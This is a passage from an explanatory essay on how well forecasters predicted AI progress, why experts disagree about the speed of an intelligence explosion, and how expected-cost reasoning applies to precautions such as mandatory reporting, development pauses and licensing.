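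Forecasters' past records can help show whom to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the set soon after the survey closed. Participants in another survey did better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they were about right on AI test scores in 2025 but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030, 17 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date for human-level AI.

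These records are a reason to take early dates more seriously, but not to expect a particular takeoff speed. Forecasting test scores a year ahead is much easier than forecasting what happens after AI passes human level. The second survey may also have attracted people who already expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says it helps to track a worldview in which automated AI research leads to a surge in AI's abilities.

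Tegmark's conclusion is therefore right in a limited sense. The disagreement justifies wide uncertainty about how fast a takeoff would be, but it doesn't justify even odds or mean that nothing can be learned. Some experts disagree about things researchers can measure, such as how much AI can achieve without more compute. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a useful way to find such disagreements. In a small pilot, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 people with strong general forecasting records predicted how AI would progress in several hypothetical situations. If two people still disagree after assuming the same facts about AI's abilities, they must disagree about what those facts imply.

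### Preparing for something that may not happen

People often support precautions against outcomes they consider unlikely. In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, although their median estimate of the chance of a jump to vastly superhuman AI within two years was 10%. Safety research has other uses, so this result doesn't show that they wanted to prepare for an intelligence explosion, but it does show that people can consider one unlikely and still want safety research to have a higher priority.

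By the same reasoning as for home insurance, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Suppose an explosion has a probability of *p* and would do $10 trillion of harm:

| Precaution (illustrative figures) | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Worthwhile if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by AI companies | $200 million | 0.1% | 2% |
| Long pause in AI development | $1 trillion | 50% | 20% |

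Someone who puts the probability of an explosion at 10% should support the reporting but oppose the pause, while someone who puts it at 30% should support both. Although their estimates differ by a factor of three, they should still agree on the reporting, which is the less burdensome precaution.

Field and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their participants were divided over red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers. One worry was that a precise limit, such as a test score, can stop reflecting the danger it is supposed to detect. Another was that a limit set too early could block useful work. But almost all participants supported more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Such reports help people decide later whether they need stronger measures.

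Some precautions have to begin early because they take a long time. In Chan and colleagues' projection, progress becomes ten times as fast 17 months after full automation. If a safeguard takes three years to build, work on it has to start at least 19 months before full automation to be ready by then. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest writing emergency plans, rehearsing an explosion in war games and developing ways to pause particular AI work in data centres. Forethought adds that governments could remove the bureaucratic obstacles that stop them using advanced AI. A government could do much of this without deciding that an explosion is likely, and most of it would also be useful in a slower takeoff.

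One objection is that this reasoning can justify preparing for almost anything. If the harm in the example were $1,000 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the pause would be worthwhile at a probability of just 0.2%. People can make a story more frightening by raising the stakes, and they can't reliably tell a probability of 0.2% from one of 0.002%. Vivid stories also tend to seem more likely than they are, because each added detail makes them easier to imagine but *less* probable. If Tegmark's Omega story needs five separate things to go right, and each has an even chance, its probability is about 3%.

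The objection is a good reason not to base policy on one detailed story. It is a weaker reason not to prepare for an explosion in general, which could happen in many ways, with or without a secret team. A general explosion also has evidence behind it, unlike a story that is merely vivid. Researchers have measured how fast AI software improves, and METR has estimated that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. The possibility also deserves more weight than an untestable story because evidence could make it less likely. If companies found that huge numbers of AI researchers achieve little without more compute, a software-driven explosion would look much less likely.

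High stakes can also count against a precaution. Suppose a strict licensing system would prevent a tenth of the harm from an explosion, but has a 1% chance of doing as much harm as an explosion would, by giving one company or government too much power. If an explosion has a 20% chance, the system prevents an expected 2% of an explosion's harm and adds an expected 1%, so it is worth having. If the chance is 1%, the system prevents only 0.1% and still adds 1%, so it does ten times as much expected harm as good. Larger stakes don't change this comparison, because they raise both sides equally. Supporters of such a precaution therefore need evidence that an explosion is reasonably likely, not only that it would be terrible.
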